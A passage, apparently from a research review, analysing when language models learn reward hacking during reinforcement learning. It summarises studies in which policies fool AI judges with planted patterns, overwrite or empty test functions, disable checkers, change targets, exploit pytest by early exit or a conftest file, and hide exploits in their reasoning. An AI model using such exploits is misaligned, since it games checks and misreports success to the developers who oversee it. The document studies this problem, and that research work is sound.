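| Judge | Pattern | Starting probability | Acceptance rate | Exposure | First exploited? |
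|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "advanced algorithms" sentence | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| | Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

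Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the step at which it began was about 280 divided by the exposure, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. The unplanted patterns would have had a combined exposure below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every one. If the same relation held at exposures that low, which nobody has tested, their exploitation would have begun at around step 10,000.

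Blocking a loophole delayed exploitation only slightly. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training twice, each time adding a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited in the previous run. Both times, the policy exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

These results come from one small policy, one kind of math problem and a list of patterns known in advance. The planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 4% in the runs with two patterns, far more than would be likely to occur by accident. A larger policy might also find loopholes that are not on the list.

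### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 but did not lead to exploitation. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so they were no stricter on the easy problems.

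The difference arises because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, so an accepted answer on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem.

Rejected attempts matter as well. If a judge accepts a pattern with probability a and accepts answers in general with probability q, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

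(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

R1-Distill-Verifier accepts "{" at a rate of a = 0.63. For a policy that usually fails (q = 0.21), the average advantage of "{" is about +1.0, so training favors it. For a policy that usually succeeds (q = 0.64), the average advantage is about −0.02, so "{" does no better than an honest attempt and training does not favor it. This difference arises even when the exploit is equally common at the start and the judge accepts it equally often.

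The two sets of problems also differed somewhat in their sources, and Lyu and colleagues didn't train on hard and easy problems from a single source. But the gap in acceptance rates remained when they looked at one source alone.

### How a better exploit takes over

The formula also explains why a second exploit replaced the first in the run with "{" and "Thought process:". The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40. As "{" made up more of the policy's answers, the general acceptance rate q approached a, the 69% rate at which the judge accepted "{", and the advantage of "{" shrank toward zero. "Thought process:" still had an advantage because the judge accepted it 86% of the time. It passed the threshold at step 50 and had replaced "{" by the end of the run.

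Six runs had a second exploit like this, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. Training therefore moved toward the higher-scoring exploit, as the claim about extreme solutions would predict, but it could do so only while the policy still sampled that exploit. In one run, the pattern that the judge accepted more often disappeared from the policy's answers before it could replace the first exploit, and the first exploit remained.

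The lone "{" shows how much measures of distance can differ. It is about as extreme as an answer to a math problem can get, with no working, number or words. It was also by far the best of the 14 exploits against Qwen3.6-35B. Yet Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that training would not lead the policy to exploit this judge when "{" made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, or six in 2,000. Planting more examples made the policy try "{" more often, though it remained just as strange an answer.

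### Biases that come along with good answers

Other flaws in AI judges are milder and need no planted examples. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such biases into a judge. One copy of the judge graded each answer by a rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and health questions, with one bias per run.

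The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues linked this variation to whether the feature already tended to appear in successful answers. They measured that tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

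| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | A fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Certain closing phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | A polite or reassuring ending | 1.02 | 68 |
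| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

The leakage that Moya and colleagues describe is a likely explanation, since it would promote features associated with good answers and suppress those associated with bad ones. But six runs can't firmly establish the pattern, and the odds ratio ignores how common a feature already is. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity is why the other two biases were never exploited.

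After onset, most of the features became much more common within 100 steps, but the three-part format took about 140 steps just to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to this pace. The format spread slowly because it was harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

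Adding a line of self-praise to the end of an answer is a much smaller change than replacing the whole answer with "{", but learning to do so lowered the policy's score on a benchmark of health questions. The policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without any bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

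## Overwriting the tests

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their exploits because the policy almost never produced them on its own. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) wanted a loophole that a small model would discover during training, without planted examples or any suggestion that it cheat. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode.

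According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The prompt didn't include the function or any indication that the model could replace it. But if the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. An answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more if it passed whichever tests ran.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Wong and colleagues then ran GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. In every run without a countermeasure, hacked answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps. The model's replacement test functions did little or no checking. Some stopped immediately, some printed results without comparing them to anything, and some checked for the wrong answers that the faulty solution gave. On new problems, the trained model hacked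 about 79% of the time. In another 14% of answers, it overrode the tests even though its solution was correct.

This is the exploit behind the earlier worked example, with a rarity of about 7 nats. By the other measures it was close to ordinary behavior. It added a few lines to the end of an ordinary-looking program and earned the maximum of 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. But the model solved only about 20% of the training problems at the start.

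### Was the model confused?

Two comparisons suggest that the trained model wasn't writing its own test function just because it read the prompt as a request for one. The untrained model hacked in about 0% of evaluation answers, and so did a model given the same training with the loophole closed. If the wording alone caused the behavior, both should have shown it. Wong and colleagues also varied the function's name at evaluation, drawing from ten similar names, so the trained model couldn't succeed by reciting a memorized one.

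These controls show that training with the loophole produced the behavior, but not that the model understood what it was doing. Training reinforces a misreading that happens to earn reward just as readily as a deliberate trick.

Two variants of the prompt test this more directly. One explained that run_tests() checks the solution with assert statements and raises an error if any check fails. The other said that writing a function with that name would overwrite the evaluation. The model learned to hack under both, but its hacking rate reached only about 21% with the explanation of how the tests work. Some of the original 79% may have depended on the vague prompt. The clearer wording may also have made useless tests rarer at the start. Each variant had only one run, so the difference could also be chance.

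### From honest tests to empty ones

Language models, like programmers, often write tests for their own code. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave the same kind of loophole to two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Both overrode the tests in a large fraction of answers from the first step, but most of these answers failed because the models had written genuine checks that their own solutions didn't pass.

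Overriding then became less common from about step 10. It came back after about step 25 with functions that printed results instead of checking them, and these became the dominant form. The same pattern appeared in five runs of each model. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. Qwen3-4B, trained the same way, reached 79.0%, which agrees with the original experiment.

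Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in between taught the models what a passable output looks like, but there is a simpler possibility. Overriding the tests scored badly on average, so training made it rarer, but the few overrides that checked nothing always earned full marks. Those could have been becoming more common the whole time, while still too rare at first to show up in the total. Overriding the tests was therefore ordinary behavior for these two models, and only the kind that always passed was rare.

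One experiment suggests that overriding can also spread without any reward for hacks. Wong and colleagues used a perfect detector to remove every hacked answer from the updates, but attempts to override the tests still increased, and hacks rose to 0.9% of evaluation answers. Correct answers that happened to override the tests stayed in the updates, and reinforcing them presumably made overriding more likely. This is a path in the sense used earlier, because the policy can move from useful tests to superfluous ones to empty ones without any step lowering its reward.

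How much reward a model could earn by solving problems honestly also mattered. Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers per step could contribute to the update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking became dominant sooner. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini never began hacking successfully, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. A later paper from the first project, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), likewise found that adding easier problems can reduce hacking.

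### Predicting the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs to test whether the onset of hacking can be predicted before training. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. They used two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and two loopholes. In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite the tests, as before. In the other 20, they prompted the model for minimal code that passed the examples shown, and passing those examples was enough for full marks.

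A policy with a higher initial hacking rate didn't always reach onset sooner, and in one comparison it took substantially longer. The second loophole suggests one possible reason. Before training, many of the programs that passed only the examples were simply wrong, and programs with the example answers written into them were much rarer, yet the rarer kind came to dominate. A starting rate that counts both kinds together is little help in predicting when the rarer kind will spread.

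Onset also depended on the training recipe. It came sooner when the model wrote more answers per problem, as one would expect if the model must first find the exploit by chance. It also varied with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with the order of the problems. Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come later in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

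To predict all this cheaply, they built a simulator that contains no language model. For each problem it stores only the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack, or something else. At each step it takes the problems that the recipe prescribes, draws answers at random from the current probabilities, and computes each answer's advantage as GRPO does. It then updates every problem, including the ones it didn't sample. Apart from some smoothing, the rule is

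Δ ← (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where Δ is how far training has shifted the log-odds of a behavior on one problem and η is the learning rate. Both A and b depend on the answers just drawn. The A term strengthens or weakens shifts that have already happened, while b adds new ones, so a hack rewarded on one problem can become more likely on another. The researchers fit the numbers behind A and b to real runs.

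The fitted b values also show which problems spread hacking most. In the example for the top-ranked problem, the program returned stored answers for three inputs and 0 for nearly everything else.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one. They had run each recipe ten times. The simulator's predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, so onset evidently varies a good deal by chance between runs of the same recipe.

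One of the eight recipes lowers both errors. It used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, and both methods predicted its onset with an error of exactly zero. If a run never reached onset, the researchers recorded its final step as the onset, and the typical run with this recipe probably never reached it. Without this recipe, the two errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four problem orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The policy, the problems and the loophole were the same, so the exploit's starting probability can't account for the difference.

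### A hidden keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) makes the bolder claim that training can find an exploit however rare it is. Prime Intellect sells computing for training, and the article also offers free credits to people who want to run such experiments. In a small demonstration, the company trained Llama-3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded any story that contained a certain word. It used a separate run for each word, with 100 steps per run and 128 stories per step.

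| Rewarded word | Starting probability | Expected stories with the word per step | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The starting probabilities are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories. In that case "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

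According to Prime Intellect, each doubling of the starting probability saves about 3 to 5 steps when that probability is above 1%, and the relationship flattens below that. The estimate of 3 to 5 steps is based on only two words, because "whisper" started above the halfway mark. The flattening doesn't fit the table well. Each doubling saved about 3 steps between "midnight" and "forgotten", about 15 between "ocean" and "midnight", and more than 55 between "Tuesday" and "copper". Each doubling therefore seems to save more steps at lower probabilities.

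The article also describes rare words as following the same exponential rise as common ones, only later. The odds of "midnight" grew by about 26% per step on average. At that pace, "Tuesday" would have reached half the stories in about 28 steps. Waiting for the word to appear would add only about five steps on average if its true rate was 0.16%, but nearly 40 if it was 0.02%.

"Tuesday" may also have been harder to work into a story. It was about as rare as "copper" at the start, but rewarding it changed the stories much more. For example, the share that mentioned iron rose by 20 percentage points, and the share with the word "seven" rose by 12. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-colored leaves.

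Prime Intellect adds the condition that the exploit must have a nonzero starting probability, but almost any exploit meets that condition in a language model. The rarest word in the test turned up about once every five steps. The experiment therefore shows that an exploit can be rare enough to escape a casual check and still come to dominate the policy's behavior. It provides no evidence about exploits that a run would never sample, such as rewriting the score file in the shop example.

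In a second set of experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the model also had a visible task with up to nine requirements, such as avoiding commas. When the model had to meet every requirement to score at all, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half the answers after 38 steps. This took 47 or 51 steps when the visible task was so easy that the model started with a perfect score, and 58 or 77 when the model could improve gradually on the visible task.

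The results for easy tasks seem to be the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues found, since none of their policies exploited a judge on easy problems. The reward designs explain the difference. Adding "silver" earned points on top of a perfect answer, so it still raised the reward after the model had mastered the task. Fooling a judge or overwriting the tests earns only the same reward as a correct answer.

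### Why the rarity thresholds disagree

In the main judge experiments, no pattern spread from an exposure below 1.92 expected rewarded examples per step, but overwriting the tests and "Tuesday" both spread from about a tenth of that.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Prime Intellect, "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure at the start | 1.92 or more | 0.23 at most | about 0.2 |
| Answers per step | 256 | 256 | 128 |
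| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |
| Length of run | 300 steps | 200 steps | 100 steps |
| What counts as taking off | a rise of 5 percentage points | more hacks than correct answers | half of all stories |

The figure for overwritten tests is an upper limit because the 0.09% includes attempts that failed.

Even in the judge study, the threshold isn't a strict minimum. In their runs with two planted patterns, Lyu and colleagues saw patterns with starting exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 take over later, after another exploit had already spread. Onset came at roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, so an exploit with an exposure of 0.23 would take off at around step 1,200. Their runs stopped at step 300, so a slow exploit would have looked the same as an impossible one.

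Learning rates probably account for much of the rest. The rate in the test-overwriting experiment was about 70 times the one Lyu and colleagues used, but that ratio overstates the difference. Wong and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for training all the weights, and that the two methods learn equally well in reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues list no LoRA settings, so they presumably trained all the weights. After adjusting for that tenfold difference, the updates in the test-overwriting experiment were about 7 times as large as theirs.

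If onset comes 7 times sooner with updates 7 times as large, the predicted step falls from 1,200 to about 170. Hacks outnumbered correct answers by step 80 to 100. For "Tuesday", the same reasoning gives about step 140 if Prime Intellect also used LoRA, and the word was in nearly half the stories by step 100. The agreement is decent for a formula extrapolated so far beyond the exposures it came from, but the calculation is rough because the best learning rate isn't a direct measure of how fast a behavior spreads, and the three studies define takeoff differently. Deng and colleagues' experiments also suggest that onset depends on the learning rate. Their slow recipe cut it by a little more than half, which was apparently enough to keep a typical run from reaching onset.

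The problems and group sizes also favored overwriting the tests. A lone success has an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 answers, compared with 2.6 in a group of 8, the size that Lyu and colleagues used. On the hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' set, an exploit often shared its group with an honest success. Wong and colleagues removed only the problems that their model always solved, so their set probably included many that it never solved. An exploit on one of those problems would have had no honest successes in its group.

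One run makes any fixed threshold look doubtful. Wong and colleagues penalized hacks using a detector deliberately made wrong 10% of the time. Nine out of ten hacks earned only 0.5 points, and the tenth went undetected and earned 3.5. At the start, the expected number of fully rewarded hacks was only about 0.02 per step, yet hacking still took over in one of three runs. The average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, while a wrong answer without a hack earned 0.5, so once hacks were common enough for the average to matter, training kept favoring them. Correct answers that overrode the tests mostly avoided the penalty and may have helped keep the behavior going until then.

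A higher learning rate doesn't obviously explain why other attempts failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained larger Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The problem descriptions even contained hints. Across many variations of the training, the models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

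EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. This needn't conflict with the other results. Overwriting the tests worked on every problem in the LeetCode set, so one discovery was useful on all of them, while each of the 26 exploits worked only where the grader had the matching flaw. But EleutherAI didn't report the starting probabilities or learning rates for these runs, so the exploits may have been too rare, or the updates too small. A direct test would train one policy on one loophole at several learning rates, hold the exploit's starting probability fixed, and continue the runs with low learning rates for well over a thousand steps.

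## Coding exploits that needed examples or hints

Like EleutherAI, other researchers have had trouble getting models to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf language models on a task with an easy loophole, and only two learned to use it.

The task comes from the Countdown number game. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, into an expression equal to a target. It receives two short files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other with a function that checks the answer. The model has to write out both files in its reply, and it earns the reward if the returned function accepts the returned expression. It can therefore pass by changing the target or by making the function accept anything. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as cheating if it passes without solving the original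 problem.

This loophole takes little effort to exploit, because the model has to copy out the checking function anyway and a function that always returns True is shorter than the real one. The prompt also mentions that only a passing test earns a reward. Yet in six of the eight models, reinforcement learning improved the arithmetic and didn't lead to cheating. With the paper's settings, each run produced more than 100,000 answers, so an exploit with a starting probability of one in 10,000 would have appeared about ten times. Khalifa and colleagues don't give the starting probabilities, so the exploit may never have appeared in these runs, or it may have appeared but lost out to honest solutions, which earn the same reward.

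### About 190 cheating examples

Before a second round of reinforcement learning runs, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do with such data. In roughly 190 of these solutions (about 1.2%), o4-mini had cheated by disabling the check when it couldn't find an answer. Lyu and colleagues planted some of their judge exploits at the same rate.

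Cheating was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but it then rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, two of the three larger models that had resisted before. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, still hardly ever cheated. Two of the smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

A control run shows that the cheating examples were responsible. When the researchers repeated the training without them on Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the problems honestly.

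Even if only 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples disable the check, they can bring that exploit much closer to a model's ordinary behavior. If Qwen2.5-7B originally disabled the check once in a million answers, and after fine-tuning did so as often as its examples did, the exploit's rarity would fall from 13.8 nats to 4.4. At 256 answers per step, the average wait for the first exploit would shrink from about 3,900 steps to less than one, and each step would contain about three exploits. That is above 1.92 expected examples per step, the level below which no pattern spread in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. The original rate is a guess, and the fine-tuned model may have cheated less often than its examples. But o4-mini cheated on problems it couldn't solve, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to cheat mostly on hard problems, where a lone success gets the largest advantage.

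The small models might have resisted because they saw too few cheating examples, or because honest examples heavily outnumbered them. To study the second possibility, Khalifa and colleagues trained three models, each with about 3 billion weights, on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating. All three models cheated earlier when the share was larger. Llama-3.2-3B's final cheating rate was around 80% with every set. With 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B leveled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%, while with the larger shares both reached between 45% and 52%.

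The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after about 190 cheating examples among 15,600, but reached 80% after only 100 among 2,000. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the three small sets, because the larger set also contained many more honest solutions. A model that had learned more arithmetic from them would have less to gain from cheating.

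### Changing the target or disabling the check

One problem in the paper has the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, tried three sums and got 29, 163 and 175. It suggested that the problem might contain an error, and then handed in 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 with the target changed to 175. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on the cheating examples first, also failed to find a solution. It replaced the checking function with one that always returns True and left the expression empty. (The problem does have a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10.)

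Both models were very consistent in how they cheated.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B, cheating examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheated | 60% | 85% |
| Share of these that changed the target | 100% | 0.04% |
| Share of these that disabled the check | 0% | 99.96% |

Changing the target is probably closer to the model's ordinary behavior than rewriting the checking function. A failed attempt already ends with an expression that equals the wrong number, and the model has to write a target into the file anyway. If it writes that number as the target, by mistake or otherwise, the answer passes. Rewriting the checking function doesn't follow as naturally from a failed attempt.

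Disabling the check is the better exploit, though, because it works every time. Changing the target works only if the model calculates its own expression correctly and uses every number once. Reinforcement learning alone seems to have found a nearby exploit and missed a more reliable one, much as the Lego arm flipped the brick. Once the model could turn most of its failures into passes, it may also have had little to gain from disabling the check.

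The evidence for this is thin because it compares two models of different sizes, and the larger one was imitating the kind of cheating in its examples. Qwen2.5-3B cheated in about 60% of answers with no examples, but in the experiment with 2,000 examples, 5% of them cheating, it leveled off at 19%. The 1,900 honest solutions may have improved its arithmetic and led it to change the target less often. If so, mixing examples of a distant exploit with many honest ones can suppress a nearer exploit.

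Training on one exploit can also make a different one more common. Khalifa and colleagues tested some of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, showed them a few of the tests, and counted cheating among the solutions that passed those tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 3% to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown. The models mostly cheated by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs, an exploit they hadn't practiced on Countdown.

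### Describing the exploits in prompts and documents

Researchers can also tell a model about an exploit without demonstrating it. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on the company's own coding tasks. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits. In others, they first trained the model on synthetic documents containing the same information, which were invented texts in the style of news articles, blog posts or research papers.

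There were three exploits, all of which fool pytest, a common testing program for the language Python:

- ending the program with a success code before any test has run
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything
- adding a settings file, which pytest loads automatically, that reports failed tests as passed

According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic had a very hard time getting Claude to find exploits without examples or hints. The remark is second-hand and includes no numbers, so we can't tell from it how rare the exploits were.

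In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute published a reproduction with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, with 7 to 120 billion weights, on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. When the descriptions came from about 70,000 training documents instead of the prompt, both Olmo models learned the exploits and neither GPT-OSS model did. All four learned them when the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt.

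Training on the documents alone brought the exploits only slightly closer to the models' ordinary behavior. Afterward, the models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. But on coding problems that neither described nor encouraged the exploits, they still used them extremely rarely. To get the models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups of answers and let each update raise a rare choice's probability by more.

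Their comparison runs closed the loopholes, so it remains unclear whether the Olmo models would have found the exploits without help. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta came closer to testing this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained four other open models for 500 steps on hard programming problems, and all four learned to exploit pytest, whether the help came from the prompt or from documents. For two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, they also trained one version by reinforcement learning without documents and another on documents without reinforcement learning. Both versions rarely passed even the exploitable tests, so they were neither solving many problems nor cheating often.

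This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can need help to find an exploit. But the problems were so hard that the models without documents almost never earned the main reward, so training had little to reinforce. On easier problems, a model without documents might learn to solve them honestly, or find an exploit by chance during training.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's four models, had resisted the cheating examples in Countdown. After training on documents, it learned to exploit pytest, mainly by ending the program early. Its earlier resistance to cheating was therefore specific to the task or the training rather than general. The exploits also varied between models trained on the same documents. Gemma-3-12B also ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B more often used the settings file.

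### Information and approval

Documents can change a model's behavior by explaining how an exploit works or by presenting it as normal. The documents from Meta described all three exploits as misaligned behavior that developers worry about. The models learned the exploits anyway, so presenting them as normal wasn't necessary.

Presenting reward hacking as acceptable may still help a model learn exploits. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They then applied reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described the exploits both to this model and to one that hadn't been trained on the documents. The model trained on the documents learned to exploit the tests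 faster and more reliably, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. Jose and Stastny credit both the information in the documents and the positive framing. Since the prompt gave both models this information, the framing seems the more likely cause, although repeated exposure to the exploits could have had a similar effect.

An earlier Anthropic experiment measured how much training on documents changes the probability of an exploit before reinforcement learning rewards it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents in which Claude always exploits its reward and another in which it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration of an exploit. The researchers trained a small Claude model on one set or the other, taught it only how to format its answers, and then gave it simple programming problems. The prompt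 included the grading code, with comments pointing out how a program could overwrite the test function.

The model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents about cheating, 0.02% without documents, and 0.01% after training on the documents about never cheating. The documents about cheating thus brought the exploit about 1.5 nats closer than it was without documents. Only the model trained on the documents about cheating succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. More realistic training afterward, of the kind used to make a model a helpful assistant, brought the rate back to about zero.

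A change from 0.02% to 0.09% would be hard to notice in testing, but it could matter in a training run. At 256 answers per step, the average wait for an attempt would fall from about 20 steps to about 4. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite its tests at the same 0.09% rate without any documents, and after training it used the exploit in most of its answers.

Later training may also hide the effect of documents without removing it. Hu, Wright and colleagues taught their models to be helpful, after which the models reasoned very little about reward. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest and exploitative answers. All the models came to exploit the grader more often, but those that had trained on the documents about cheating reasoned about reward much more than the others.

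### Exploits without a plan

EleutherAI's first study shows that a model may be able to find an exploit and still rarely use it. In one of its reinforcement learning runs with Qwen3 models, the measure of exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward for solving problems. Even that slow rise overstates the cheating, because many apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests missed.

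EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in less than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted. A few exploits, such as replacing the grader's comparison functions with fake ones, appeared only after fine-tuning.

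A second EleutherAI study, which estimated exploit rates with importance sampling, examined how exploits emerge in GPT-OSS-20B. It used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so no reward selected for exploits. The researchers trained the model on examples of 14 of the 26 exploit types and watched for other types during training.

The more complicated exploits tended to appear later. Two exploits were present at the first checkpoint. In one, the program accepted an extra argument through which the grader passed the right answer. In the other, the program contained a phrase that made the grader skip the tests. Four types didn't appear until checkpoint 25 or later, including searching the grader's memory for the expected output and installing a hook that monitors the grader's variables as it runs.

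EleutherAI notes that the pattern isn't clear-cut. Another of the late types only requires the program to supply its own checking function that always returns True, which is no more complicated than what Qwen2.5-7B did in Countdown. Chance may also have affected the order early on. Even with 64 attempts at each of the 62 problems of these four types, an exploit with a true rate of 0.02% would be missed almost half the time. But by checkpoint 15 the rate across all types was 0.45%, so these four had probably become rarer than average.

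Words such as "cheat" and "bypass" were missing from the reasoning behind most early exploits, but they became common as training went on.

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Exploits without such words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 56 | 35 |
| 44 | 192 | 32 |

EleutherAI's view that the early exploits were mostly accidents would fit the changed targets in Countdown, where an exploit can begin as a failed attempt. But the lack of a written plan is weak evidence of an accident, because a model can learn to produce an exploit without first writing one. After training on documents and with reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B ended programs before the tests could run, and it hid this in its reasoning in 99.6% of the cases that Meta's researchers confirmed. These were unlikely to all be accidents.

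### Does ordinary text already supply the help?

These difficulties might mean that a policy won't find exploits far from its ordinary behavior until someone gives it examples or hints. Or ordinary pretraining text, which includes many programming manuals and bug reports, may already make the policy likely enough to try most of them.

The exploits in these experiments consist of standard Python features, which gives the second view some support. Before reinforcement learning and without synthetic documents, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could already identify all three of Anthropic's exploits as cheating when Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues asked it. But the questions offered only two answers and explained how each exploit would defeat the tests, and recognizing an exploit from an explanation is much easier than coming up with it while solving a programming problem.

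Yudelson and Ivanov provide stronger support. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of coding task using only reinforcement learning, with no documents about exploits and no description of them in the prompt. They report that both models learned to cheat and found their first exploits fairly easily. The models' methods included ending a program early and returning an object that compares as equal to everything, two of the three exploits that Anthropic had supplied through prompts and documents. Both models also found a universal loophole in a set of tasks meant to have none. In the most egregious cases, they replaced the programs that run the tests with dummies that always report success.

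GPT-OSS-120B is especially informative because the British reproduction also used it. There it failed to learn the exploits even after training on thousands of documents that explained them, so a lack of information can't explain the failure. The two projects used different tasks, and Yudelson and Ivanov varied the mix of tasks during training to encourage exploration. As Deng and colleagues found with overwritten tests, when an exploit takes over depends on the training recipe as well as the starting rate.

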